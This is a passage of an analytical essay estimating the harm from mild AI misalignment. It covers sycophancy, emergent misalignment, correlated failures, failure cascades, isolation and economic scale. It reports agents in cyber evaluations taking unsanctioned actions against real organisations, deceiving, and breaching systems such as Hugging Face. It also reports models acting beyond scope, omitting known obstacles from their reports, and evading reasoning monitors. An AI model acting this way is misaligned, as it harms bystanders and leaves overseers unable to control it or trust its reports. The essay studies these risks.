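It is much less clear how much harm the update did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote some that praised hunger. The case shows only what the model might have told a person in danger. OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health but did not estimate how many people the update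 had hurt.

Such an estimate would be hard to make. If the update had seriously harmed one in a million of those weekly users, that would be 500 people, but a trial with 10,000 users would have had only about a 1% chance of including one of them. The flaw was easy to reverse, which kept the harm from growing, but nobody knows how much harm it did in total.

### Narrow flaws that spread

GPT-4o's flaw stayed roughly the same while it lasted, but some laboratory experiments have produced flaws that spread well beyond the task on which a model learned them. These experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security holes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the result as showing that this could make a model broadly misaligned on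 open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, all unrelated to programming. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while giving worse answers to broader questions. A developer who tested only refusals might therefore conclude that nothing had changed.

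Later experiments trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports instead of code, and emergent misalignment appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. Such an adapter leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small correction, built from two lists of numbers, to one of the model's tables. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers, but the adapter needs only 10,000. Two models can therefore be almost identical internally and behave very differently, so a model's similarity to a well-behaved one is poor evidence that its misalignment is mild unless someone also checks its behaviour.

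*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave much worse answers to some questions than to others. The original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated test questions, with a moderate or high degree of overlap. This suggests that what the model learned from the training examples and its misalignment on other questions have a good deal in common internally.

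This makes the damage harder to avoid. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules, hoping the model would learn the narrow task just as well without the wider misalignment, but found no strong examples. A more direct approach is to add a KL-divergence penalty. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) used one to find ways of fine-tuning that avoid broad misalignment. To use the penalty, a developer must decide which behaviour should stay the same, which is easier when the narrow task is known in advance.

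None of this harmed the public, and the researchers chose bad training data on purpose. Still, the experiments make it seem less likely that mild misalignment will stay mild. Someone who judged one of these models only on the task it was trained for would have found a limited fault, such as careless code, and might reasonably have called the misalignment mild.

### Accidents or the steady pursuit of a wrong goal

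The best evidence for a lower estimate of harm concerns how models fail. A system is unlikely to carry out a long plan against people's wishes if it makes a different mistake each time, but it might if it makes the same mistake every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure is more common, and how that changes as tasks get longer and models get larger.

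They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and *error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

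Suppose the right answer is 10. These three imaginary systems make errors of similar size but of very different kinds.

| Answers on repeated attempts | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 or 13, equally often | 12 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI risk, adapting this measure to each task. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

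Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

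Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, their finding would mainly lower the probability of catastrophe and leave plenty of everyday harm, so its effect on expected harm would be almost the reverse of what Barnett imagined.

Two points call for caution. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, and an inconsistent system can still do serious damage when it fails. Averaging several answers removes much of the variance, as tests with o4-mini confirmed, but a system acting in the world usually can't take an action 32 times and keep the average.

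The more important reason is that the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues did not think the training objectives were meaningfully wrong for these tasks, and they warn that where an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Mild misalignment often starts with a badly specified objective. GPT-4o's flattery is an example, since averaging a hundred of its replies would still have produced a flattering answer. The study is therefore much less reassuring about models that reliably follow a slightly bad objective than about models that fail to follow a good one.

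### Agents that went beyond their task

By the summer of 2026, evaluators were testing much stronger models as agents, which work through many steps without asking a person what to do next. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that some of these agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. The report's totals imply the following breakdown.

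| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These shares are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters that normally come with the models. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made going beyond the task look like the only way to succeed. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and agents in separate runs had influenced one another, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent evidence.

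AISI found that the activity caused no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. A person reviewing the most serious attempt recognised and stopped it. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. But the institute wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

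Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of trying to complete the difficult task they had been given. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the objective included solving the exercise but left out the interests of bystanders. AISI had not specifically told the agents to respect those interests, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

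The incident also makes *The Hot Mess of AI* less reassuring. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, and a measure across runs would count some of that variation as incoherence. Yet in the worst run, the agent kept working towards its goal and changed its approach when it met resistance. Behaviour can vary from one run to the next and still be purposeful within each run. Differences between the runs explain some of the variation, but AISI notes that agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

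Other cases came to light at about the same time. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had breached the AI company Hugging Face and that Anthropic had found three incidents of unauthorised access in 141,006 evaluation runs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

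### Little damage, higher estimates of risk

As far as is known, these incidents did little damage, but they led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A system card describes how a company tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still "low" three weeks later in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, and in November for Claude Mythos 5.2.

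Harm so far and expected harm can therefore change independently. Anthropic gives its ratings in words, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as a moderate outcome, a rise in its probability from 0.1% to 0.2% increases expected harm by about half, even if everyday harm stays the same.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, justifies the rating with three claims: the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic knows about is low, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known flaws or from hidden ones that appear only in certain situations. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might be better at acting covertly, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies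 might change suddenly as they grow, and flaws that appear only in certain situations might be more harmful or harder to find than expected.

Outside reviewers have broadly accepted the rating but doubted the method. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the November system card, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating too. He thought that Anthropic's decisions about risk categories came down to "vibes" but were good most of the time.

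On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, and had sometimes acted beyond its authorised scope without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. Persistence is useful in an agent, but AISI had listed it among the reasons its agents went too far.

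OpenAI's later releases have a mixed record on the same faults. In OpenAI's tests, reported in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases.

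### What a short record can show

The known damage from these cases is small compared with how widely people use AI, which is real evidence against the idea that mild misalignment in systems like GPT-4o quickly leads to disaster. The cases also show that developers can sometimes find and reverse a flaw within days. But the record is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones.

Suppose one run in 1,000 costs 10,000 units and every other run costs 1. The expected cost is

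0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 1 ≈ 11.

Someone who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no very harmful one, and would then estimate the expected harm at 1, an eleventh of the true figure. The larger the share of expected harm that comes from rare outcomes, the more misleading an uneventful record can be, because those outcomes have not happened yet.

For the same reason, a few years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a disaster were 5% a year, four years would pass without one 81% of the time. Someone who initially thought a 5% annual risk and no risk were equally likely should still give the 5% risk a probability of about 45% after those four years, which is hardly enough of a change to justify switching careers.

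The evidence also comes mostly from systems weaker than the ones people worry about. As in the railway example, a good record at low optimisation power may be a poor guide to what happens at high power. Agents under evaluation are watched more closely than most deployed systems. Evaluators can read their logs, stop every run at once and warn the people affected. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, and if models increasingly recognise tests, good behaviour in them will become weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

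Some of the record makes AI look more dangerous than it is in normal use, because AISI deliberately removed safeguards and the fine-tuning experiments deliberately used bad data. But when a company withholds a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, the record leaves out any harm the model would have done. Such screening is a good reason to expect less harm while companies keep doing it, but it doesn't show that unscreened models would be safe. The count of incidents is also incomplete. AISI was still auditing its past evaluations when it published its report, OpenAI has said it may find more cases, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, from 9 October, on unintended actions in its evaluations and internal use.

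Near misses help fill the gap because they are far more common than disasters. The AISI incident adds almost nothing to the total damage, but it shows that capable agents will sometimes make such attempts and that people stopped the worst one. A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful attempts would still let at least one through about 40% of the time when faced with ten.

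## How far does isolation limit the harm?

Each of Barnett's three conditions (acting alone, economic isolation and geographic isolation) would have to block a different route from a small fault to a large harm. Software that acts alone can't fail alongside a thousand other systems. Economic isolation keeps a failure from spreading to the firms and people who depend on the software, and geographic isolation keeps it in one place. A system can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a trading program on a single computer in Iceland acts alone and is geographically isolated, but its orders reach markets worldwide.

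### One flaw in a thousand copies

Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of a system, and each copy has a 1% chance of a flaw that makes it fail. On average, ten copies fail, whether the flaws are independent or shared so that either all the copies fail or none do. In the shared case, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 99% chance that none do.

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm is the same in both cases. But harm often grows faster than that. When one hospital's scheduling system fails, nearby hospitals can take its patients, but if every hospital's system fails on the same day, there is nowhere to send them. A simple way to represent this is to let the harm equal N², the square of the number of copies that fail. The average of N² is the square of the average of N, plus the variance. With independent flaws, the average is 10 and the variance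 is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the expected harm is

10² + 9.9 = 109.9.

With a shared flaw it is

0.01 × 1,000² + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000.

The shared flaw does about 91 times as much expected harm, although each copy is as reliable as before. Someone who tested only one copy could not tell the two cases apart.

Most real cases lie in between. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The expected harm is then 109.9 + 9,890.1ρ.

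| Correlation between two copies' failures (ρ) | Expected number of failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,099 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5,055 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.011, which would be hard to detect, doubles the expected harm.

Shared flaws are also much less likely to produce a visible failure. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 1,000 copies work is only about 4 in 100,000, so a failure will almost certainly alert people to the problem. If any flaw is shared by all the copies, there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong. So a thousand copies that all behave well are hardly better evidence against a shared flaw than one copy that does.

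Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so if its objective is slightly wrong, it is wrong in every copy. Everyone who used the April 2025 update to GPT-4o got the same sycophantic model. Copies mostly avoid failing together because they are in different situations. A flaw that appears only in rare circumstances may affect a handful of copies at a time, unless something they all encounter, such as a date or a major news event, triggers it everywhere at once. A misaligned model with millions of users therefore seldom acts alone, though an experimental system in a laboratory may.

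### Do different models fail together?

Flaws might not be independent even if firms used models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this with more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

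Models made more similar mistakes when they shared a developer or a basic design. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for developer and design. If that trend continues, buying from several companies will provide less protection as models improve.

Later studies found similar patterns in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models' errors are equally large, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance, compared with about 53% for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

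Having models vote doesn't help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

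These similarities matter for safety because developers often use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A supervising model that makes the same mistakes as the system it supervises will miss the failures that matter most for correlated harm.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys, since good models will agree with one another when the official answer is wrong. Mistakes about law or future events also differ from misaligned objectives, so 0.77 does not belong in the table above. In AISI's cybersecurity exercise, nearly all the runs with unsanctioned actions involved a single model, which suggests that misconduct may vary more between models than factual error does. But emergent misalignment has appeared in three families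 of models, so companies that train models in similar ways could give them similar flaws without sharing any code.

### Why firms choose the same system

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease, and that firms may choose it even when all of them would be better off without it.

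An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, whose work would be worth 10, 5 and 0. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those still available. Each firm's own interviewers rank the applicants correctly half the time and at random otherwise. The two hires are then worth 12.71 in total, on average. Now a vendor offers both firms the same algorithm, which ranks the applicants correctly 53% of the time and at random otherwise. Each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, but when both use it, the average total falls to 12.65. This is because the firm that chooses second now repeats the first firm's mistake, instead of having a fresh chance to notice a good applicant the first firm missed.

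The loss here is about half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than about 54% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Individuals can still lose a great deal. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none.

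The harm from ordinary monoculture therefore looks bounded. Monoculture matters more for the larger question because firms have little reason to preserve the independence that would protect everyone from a shared flaw. A firm that chooses a slightly worse model to add variety bears the whole loss in performance, while most of the benefit goes to others.

### Agents that affect one another

Systems can also fail together because they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between sellers that are supposed to compete. The paper also lists seven risk factors: information that only some agents have,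 network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, problems of commitment and trust, group goals or abilities that no single agent has, and security weaknesses.

None of these failures requires an agent that is badly misaligned by itself. Two agents may each serve their own users faithfully and still end up in conflict because the users want incompatible things. All three failures would be impossible if each agent acted alone. But developers learn little about them from the usual tests because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, today's systems are developed and tested in isolation, although they will soon interact.

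Small errors can also build up as agents pass work along. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions about the original article the model could answer from the new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per rewrite. An editor who checked only one step might have considered that loss acceptable.

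### Failures that cause other failures

Economic isolation would have to stop a failure in one system from causing failures in others. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The original failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R),

provided that R is below 1.

| Further failures caused by each failure (R) | Expected total |
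|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

R depends on how many other systems rely on each one and how often a failure passes between them. If a system has 30 connections and each has a 3% chance of passing on a failure, R is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. Three more connections raise R to 0.99 and the total to 100. With 34 connections, R is 1.02 and the formula no longer applies, because the cascade may continue until it runs out of systems or somebody stops it. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and others in which harmful instructions could spread from one agent through a network of up to a million. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes 20 steps.

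Partial isolation can therefore help a great deal. Halving the connections from 33 to about 16 lowers the expected total from 100 to about 2. It helps much less when R is already low, since reducing R from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the total only from 2 to 1.3. Meeting the condition in Barnett's sentence helps most in a closely connected economy, where it is also hardest to meet.

Cascades vary widely in size. Suppose the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare, independent events. At R = 0.9, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, but a few very large ones raise the average to ten. An economy could therefore see many harmless failures and still be close to a disastrous one.

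Connections can absorb losses as well as spread them, but the formula treats every connection as a danger. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, studied banks that lend to one another. When a bank can't repay its debts, its creditors lose money and may fail in turn. The researchers found that dense networks are the most stable when losses are small. When losses exceed a certain size, dense connections spread failure, and networks made up of weakly connected groups are more stable.

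In a simplified version with ten banks, each bank can absorb a loss of 2 units before it fails, and one bank suddenly can't repay what it owes.

| Who lends to whom | Further failures after a loss of 9 | Further failures after a loss of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to all the others | 0 | 9 |
| Banks lend only within two separate groups of five | 4 | 4 |
| Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | 4 | 9 |

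If all ten banks lend to one another, a loss of 9 at one bank is split among its nine creditors, who lose 1 unit each and survive. A loss of 27 costs them 3 each, and they all fail. Separating the banks into two groups of five makes the small loss worse, because only four creditors share it, but it saves half the banks from the large one. In the full model, a weakly connected network shifts more of the loss onto depositors and others with a prior claim on the failed banks.

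How well the comparison with banks applies to AI depends on what passes between systems. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that a network's role in spreading trouble depends on the kind of economic interaction. A computing outage may behave like a small financial loss, since other providers can share the extra work. But false information doesn't get weaker when more firms receive it. If nine firms copy a corrupted file, each has the whole error. Connections between AI systems may therefore protect less than connections between banks, at least when the failure is a bad instruction or a wrong belief.

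### Distance and islands

Geographic isolation can mean keeping the software in one place or keeping some people out of its reach. Software is hard to contain because people can easily copy it to another continent or use it from anywhere without copying it. Physical effects are easier to contain. A system that mismanages a power station in Portugal won't cut off the power in New Zealand. A slightly misaligned system that controls local machinery, has no connection to the wider world and exists in only one copy would probably do limited harm, but mainly because it lacks connections and copies rather than because it is far away.

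Researchers have also studied whether distance could protect people from catastrophes in general. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that refuges meeting certain design criteria could keep some people alive to rebuild civilisation. According to *No Place to Hide?*, the literature often identifies large islands as good places to survive a global catastrophe because the surrounding water moderates their climate and they can close their borders easily.

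Islands look especially useful in a pandemic. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* scored islands from 0 to 1 on 14 national indicators and ranked Australia highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. Islands also did relatively well during COVID-19. Distance may help against a loss of sunlight too. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites climate studies in which a nuclear winter affects some Southern Hemisphere islands less than the northern continents, and notes that about 60% of the large eruptions in one set of ice-core records happened in the north.

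Refuges have weaknesses even against these threats. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, point to tsunamis and to diseases that birds carry. Dependence on trade is another weakness, since an island that can't produce its own fuel or medicine may soon run short of them. Similarly, *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) points out that a space station that depends on regular deliveries from Earth is not a refuge from a collapse on Earth.

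The larger problem is that an adversary, unlike a volcano or a virus, can look for survivors and for the weakest point in their protection. Average protection is therefore a good guide only to safety from accidents. Suppose an island has ten routes by which something harmful could arrive. Nine of them let it through 0.1% of the time, and the tenth lets it through 50% of the time. An accident that arrives by a random route gets in about 5% of the time. An adversary that can find the weak route gets in 50% of the time, or 87.5% of the time if it can make three independent attempts.

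An adversary can also outlast a refuge. A refuge works by letting people wait until a disaster ends, for example when the sky clears or a disease dies out. If people permanently lost control to AI, there might be no such recovery to wait for, and the AI could still reach the survivors' island. The research on refuges therefore supports Barnett's condition for AI accidents with local physical effects, such as an industrial disaster or a regional blackout, but it gives little reason to expect isolation to protect people from a capable system actively working against them.

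An agent can behave like an adversary in this sense without being hostile to anyone. If a barrier blocks its goal, it may search for weak points simply to finish its task. A capable enough agent could do this even if it is only mildly misaligned and places slightly too little value on staying within bounds.

### When isolation failed

OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents, but in July 2026 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to a METR investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). That same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations' systems in six test runs where they should have had no internet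 access.

None of Barnett's conditions held for the OpenAI agents. They did not act alone, they reached a company outside the test, and distance was irrelevant. If each agent had joined the attack independently with a probability of 1%, about 12 would have taken part. Because 700 did, the agents must have had a strong common tendency, influenced one another, or both. According to the Washington Examiner, they were trying to find a way past a common hacking evaluation. The attack fits the pattern of agents working against a barrier because it blocks a good result.

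Anthropic found that the test environment in its incidents had been set up wrongly, and it saw no deliberate attempt by the models to escape. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is somewhat reassuring about the models but much less so about isolation, because Anthropic believed the models were cut off when they weren't. The incidents occurred in only about one run in 23,500, but four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so the runs were not independent and the rate could be quite different in another set of tests.

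Barnett's claim was about software that really is isolated, and these systems turned out not to be, so neither case disproves it. Both companies were running cybersecurity tests, in which breaking into systems is the task, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an office assistant would do the same. But they do make it harder to assume that developers can simply impose isolation.

Suppose a system does 1 unit of harm if isolation holds and 1,000 if it fails, and isolation holds 99% of the time. Isolation then lowers the expected harm from 1,000 units to about 11, but about 91% of the remaining harm comes from the rare cases in which isolation fails. Estimating the harm from an isolated system therefore requires knowing how reliable the isolation is.

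### What isolation costs

Deployed systems are seldom very isolated, because people deploy a system to affect something outside it. An assistant can't answer email it can't read, and a purchasing agent that can't contact suppliers can't buy anything. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act autonomously and adapt during use to have a competitive advantage over systems that don't adapt or that keep a person in the loop, so a firm that isolates its agents may lose business to one that doesn't.

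Some forms of isolation disrupt an agent's work less than others. A developer can let an agent read a database without letting it make changes, or require a person's approval before it spends money. These limits reduce the harm from many mistakes, but they also slow the work, and approval is a weaker safeguard when one person has to review hundreds of requests a day. Isolation also makes tests less realistic, so a sealed test may miss behaviour that appears when an agent can reach the real world. Anthropic wants a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access brings to tests against the risks it creates.

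Firms also have too little reason to pay for isolation, because much of the harm falls on others. In the cascade model, a firm whose system fails suffers one failure out of an expected total of 1/(1 − R). If none of the later failures come back to it, it bears only a fraction 1 − R of the harm. That share shrinks as failures spread further, from half at R = 0.5 to a tenth at R = 0.9 and a hundredth at R = 0.99. Liability rules could correct this, but only if a court could trace the cascade back to its source and the firm could afford the damages.

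Hammond and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce correlated failures without fully isolating systems, including using a wider range of models, watching for correlated behaviour and deploying new systems gradually. Gradual deployment is especially useful against a shared flaw. In the example with 1,000 copies, suppose the company starts with ten and waits. If the copies share a flaw that appears immediately, all ten fail and the company deploys no more. The harm is then 10² = 100 instead of 1,000² = 1,000,000. Since the chance of a flaw is 1%, the expected harm falls from 10,000 to 1.

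The delay for a trial costs the company some revenue, but the system can keep all its connections once it passes. A trial works only if the flaw appears early and somebody recognises it. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update did not reveal the model's sycophancy.

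## How does the harm grow with AI's share of the economy?

A system that passes its trials goes on to do more work for more people, and so do other systems like it. The harm from their errors then depends on economic scale. A simple model is

H = c × s^b,

where H is the yearly harm from misalignment, s is the economic scale (AI's share of activity), and c is the unit cost, which is higher when errors are more damaging. The exponent b determines how steeply harm rises with the share. If the share goes from 10% to 40%, harm rises 4 times if b = 1 and 16 times if b = 2.

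Barnett's discovery that misalignment does half as much harm would halve the estimate of c. But if AI's share of the economy keeps growing, harm will reach the level originally estimated for today's share once the share has grown by a factor of 2^(1/b).

| Exponent (b) | Rise in harm when the share goes from 10% to 40% | Growth in the share that cancels a halving of the unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 300% |
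| 1 | 4 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 59% |
| 2 | 16 times | 41% |
| 3 | 64 times | 26% |

The benefits of AI probably grow roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. If b = 1, the ratio of harm to benefit stays the same as that share grows, so AI that is worth having at 10% is still worth having at 40%. If b is above 1, harm can exceed benefit as the share grows, even if no individual system gets worse.

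### What sets the exponent

Nobody knows the value of b, but it depends heavily on whether people can still do the work without AI. Suppose a shared fault stops every AI system at once, and people can step in to do at most 8% of the economy's work. If AI was doing 10% of the work, 2% goes undone. If AI was doing 40%, 32% goes undone, so a fourfold rise in AI's share makes the loss 16 times as large, as with b = 2. But if people could always cover four fifths of whatever AI does, the undone work would rise only from 2% to 8%, as with b = 1.

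This cover may well shrink. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and workers will invest less in skills that AI may soon replace, even before it does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that the most likely dangerous scenarios are ones in which very few people understand the most important domains.

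The exponent also depends on how much systems rely on one another. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs and four hundred form 79,800, about 16 times as many, so harm that arises between pairs of systems grows with the square of their number. Woods (2025) cites the Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025, which disrupted many otherwise unrelated organisations, as an example of how one breakdown can spread through interconnected infrastructure.

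Errors do more harm when nobody notices them, and they can become harder to notice as AI's share of the work, s, grows. Suppose each piece of AI work passes to another worker at random. A human would catch a mistake in it, but another AI system would miss it because it has the same flaw. The chance that AI makes the mistake and the chance that AI receives it are both proportional to s, so uncaught mistakes grow with s². They make up 1% of all handovers of flawed work when AI does 10% of the work, and 16% when it does 40%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that people watching such systems may think the checking has worked, because every system agrees and none reports a problem.

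As AI's share grows, companies can also afford better oversight, which would lower b. A company can spread the cost of a new monitoring tool over more customers, and a flaw that affects many users soon draws complaints, as GPT-4o's flattery did. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a laboratory should divide its computing power, and treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces every later danger. If b would otherwise be 2, but each fourfold rise in the share brings enough safety knowledge to halve the harm per unit, each such rise multiplies harm by 8 instead of 16, and b is effectively 1.5. This reduction depends on companies spending the money on safety, which a firm that bears little of the harm may not do.

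The exponent b may also change as the share grows. Suppose harm equals s + 10s², where s is AI's share of the economy, the first term is damage that systems do separately, and the second is damage they do together. When the share doubles from 1% to 2%, harm rises 2.2 times, which suggests that b is about 1.13. Extrapolating from that figure would put the harm at a 40% share at 64 times the harm at 1%, but under the formula it would be 182 times. Estimates of b from early evidence may therefore be too low for larger shares.

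*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear for a similar reason, since it results from many systems and their deep integration into society. This judgement about how the harm would arise doesn't provide a value for b.

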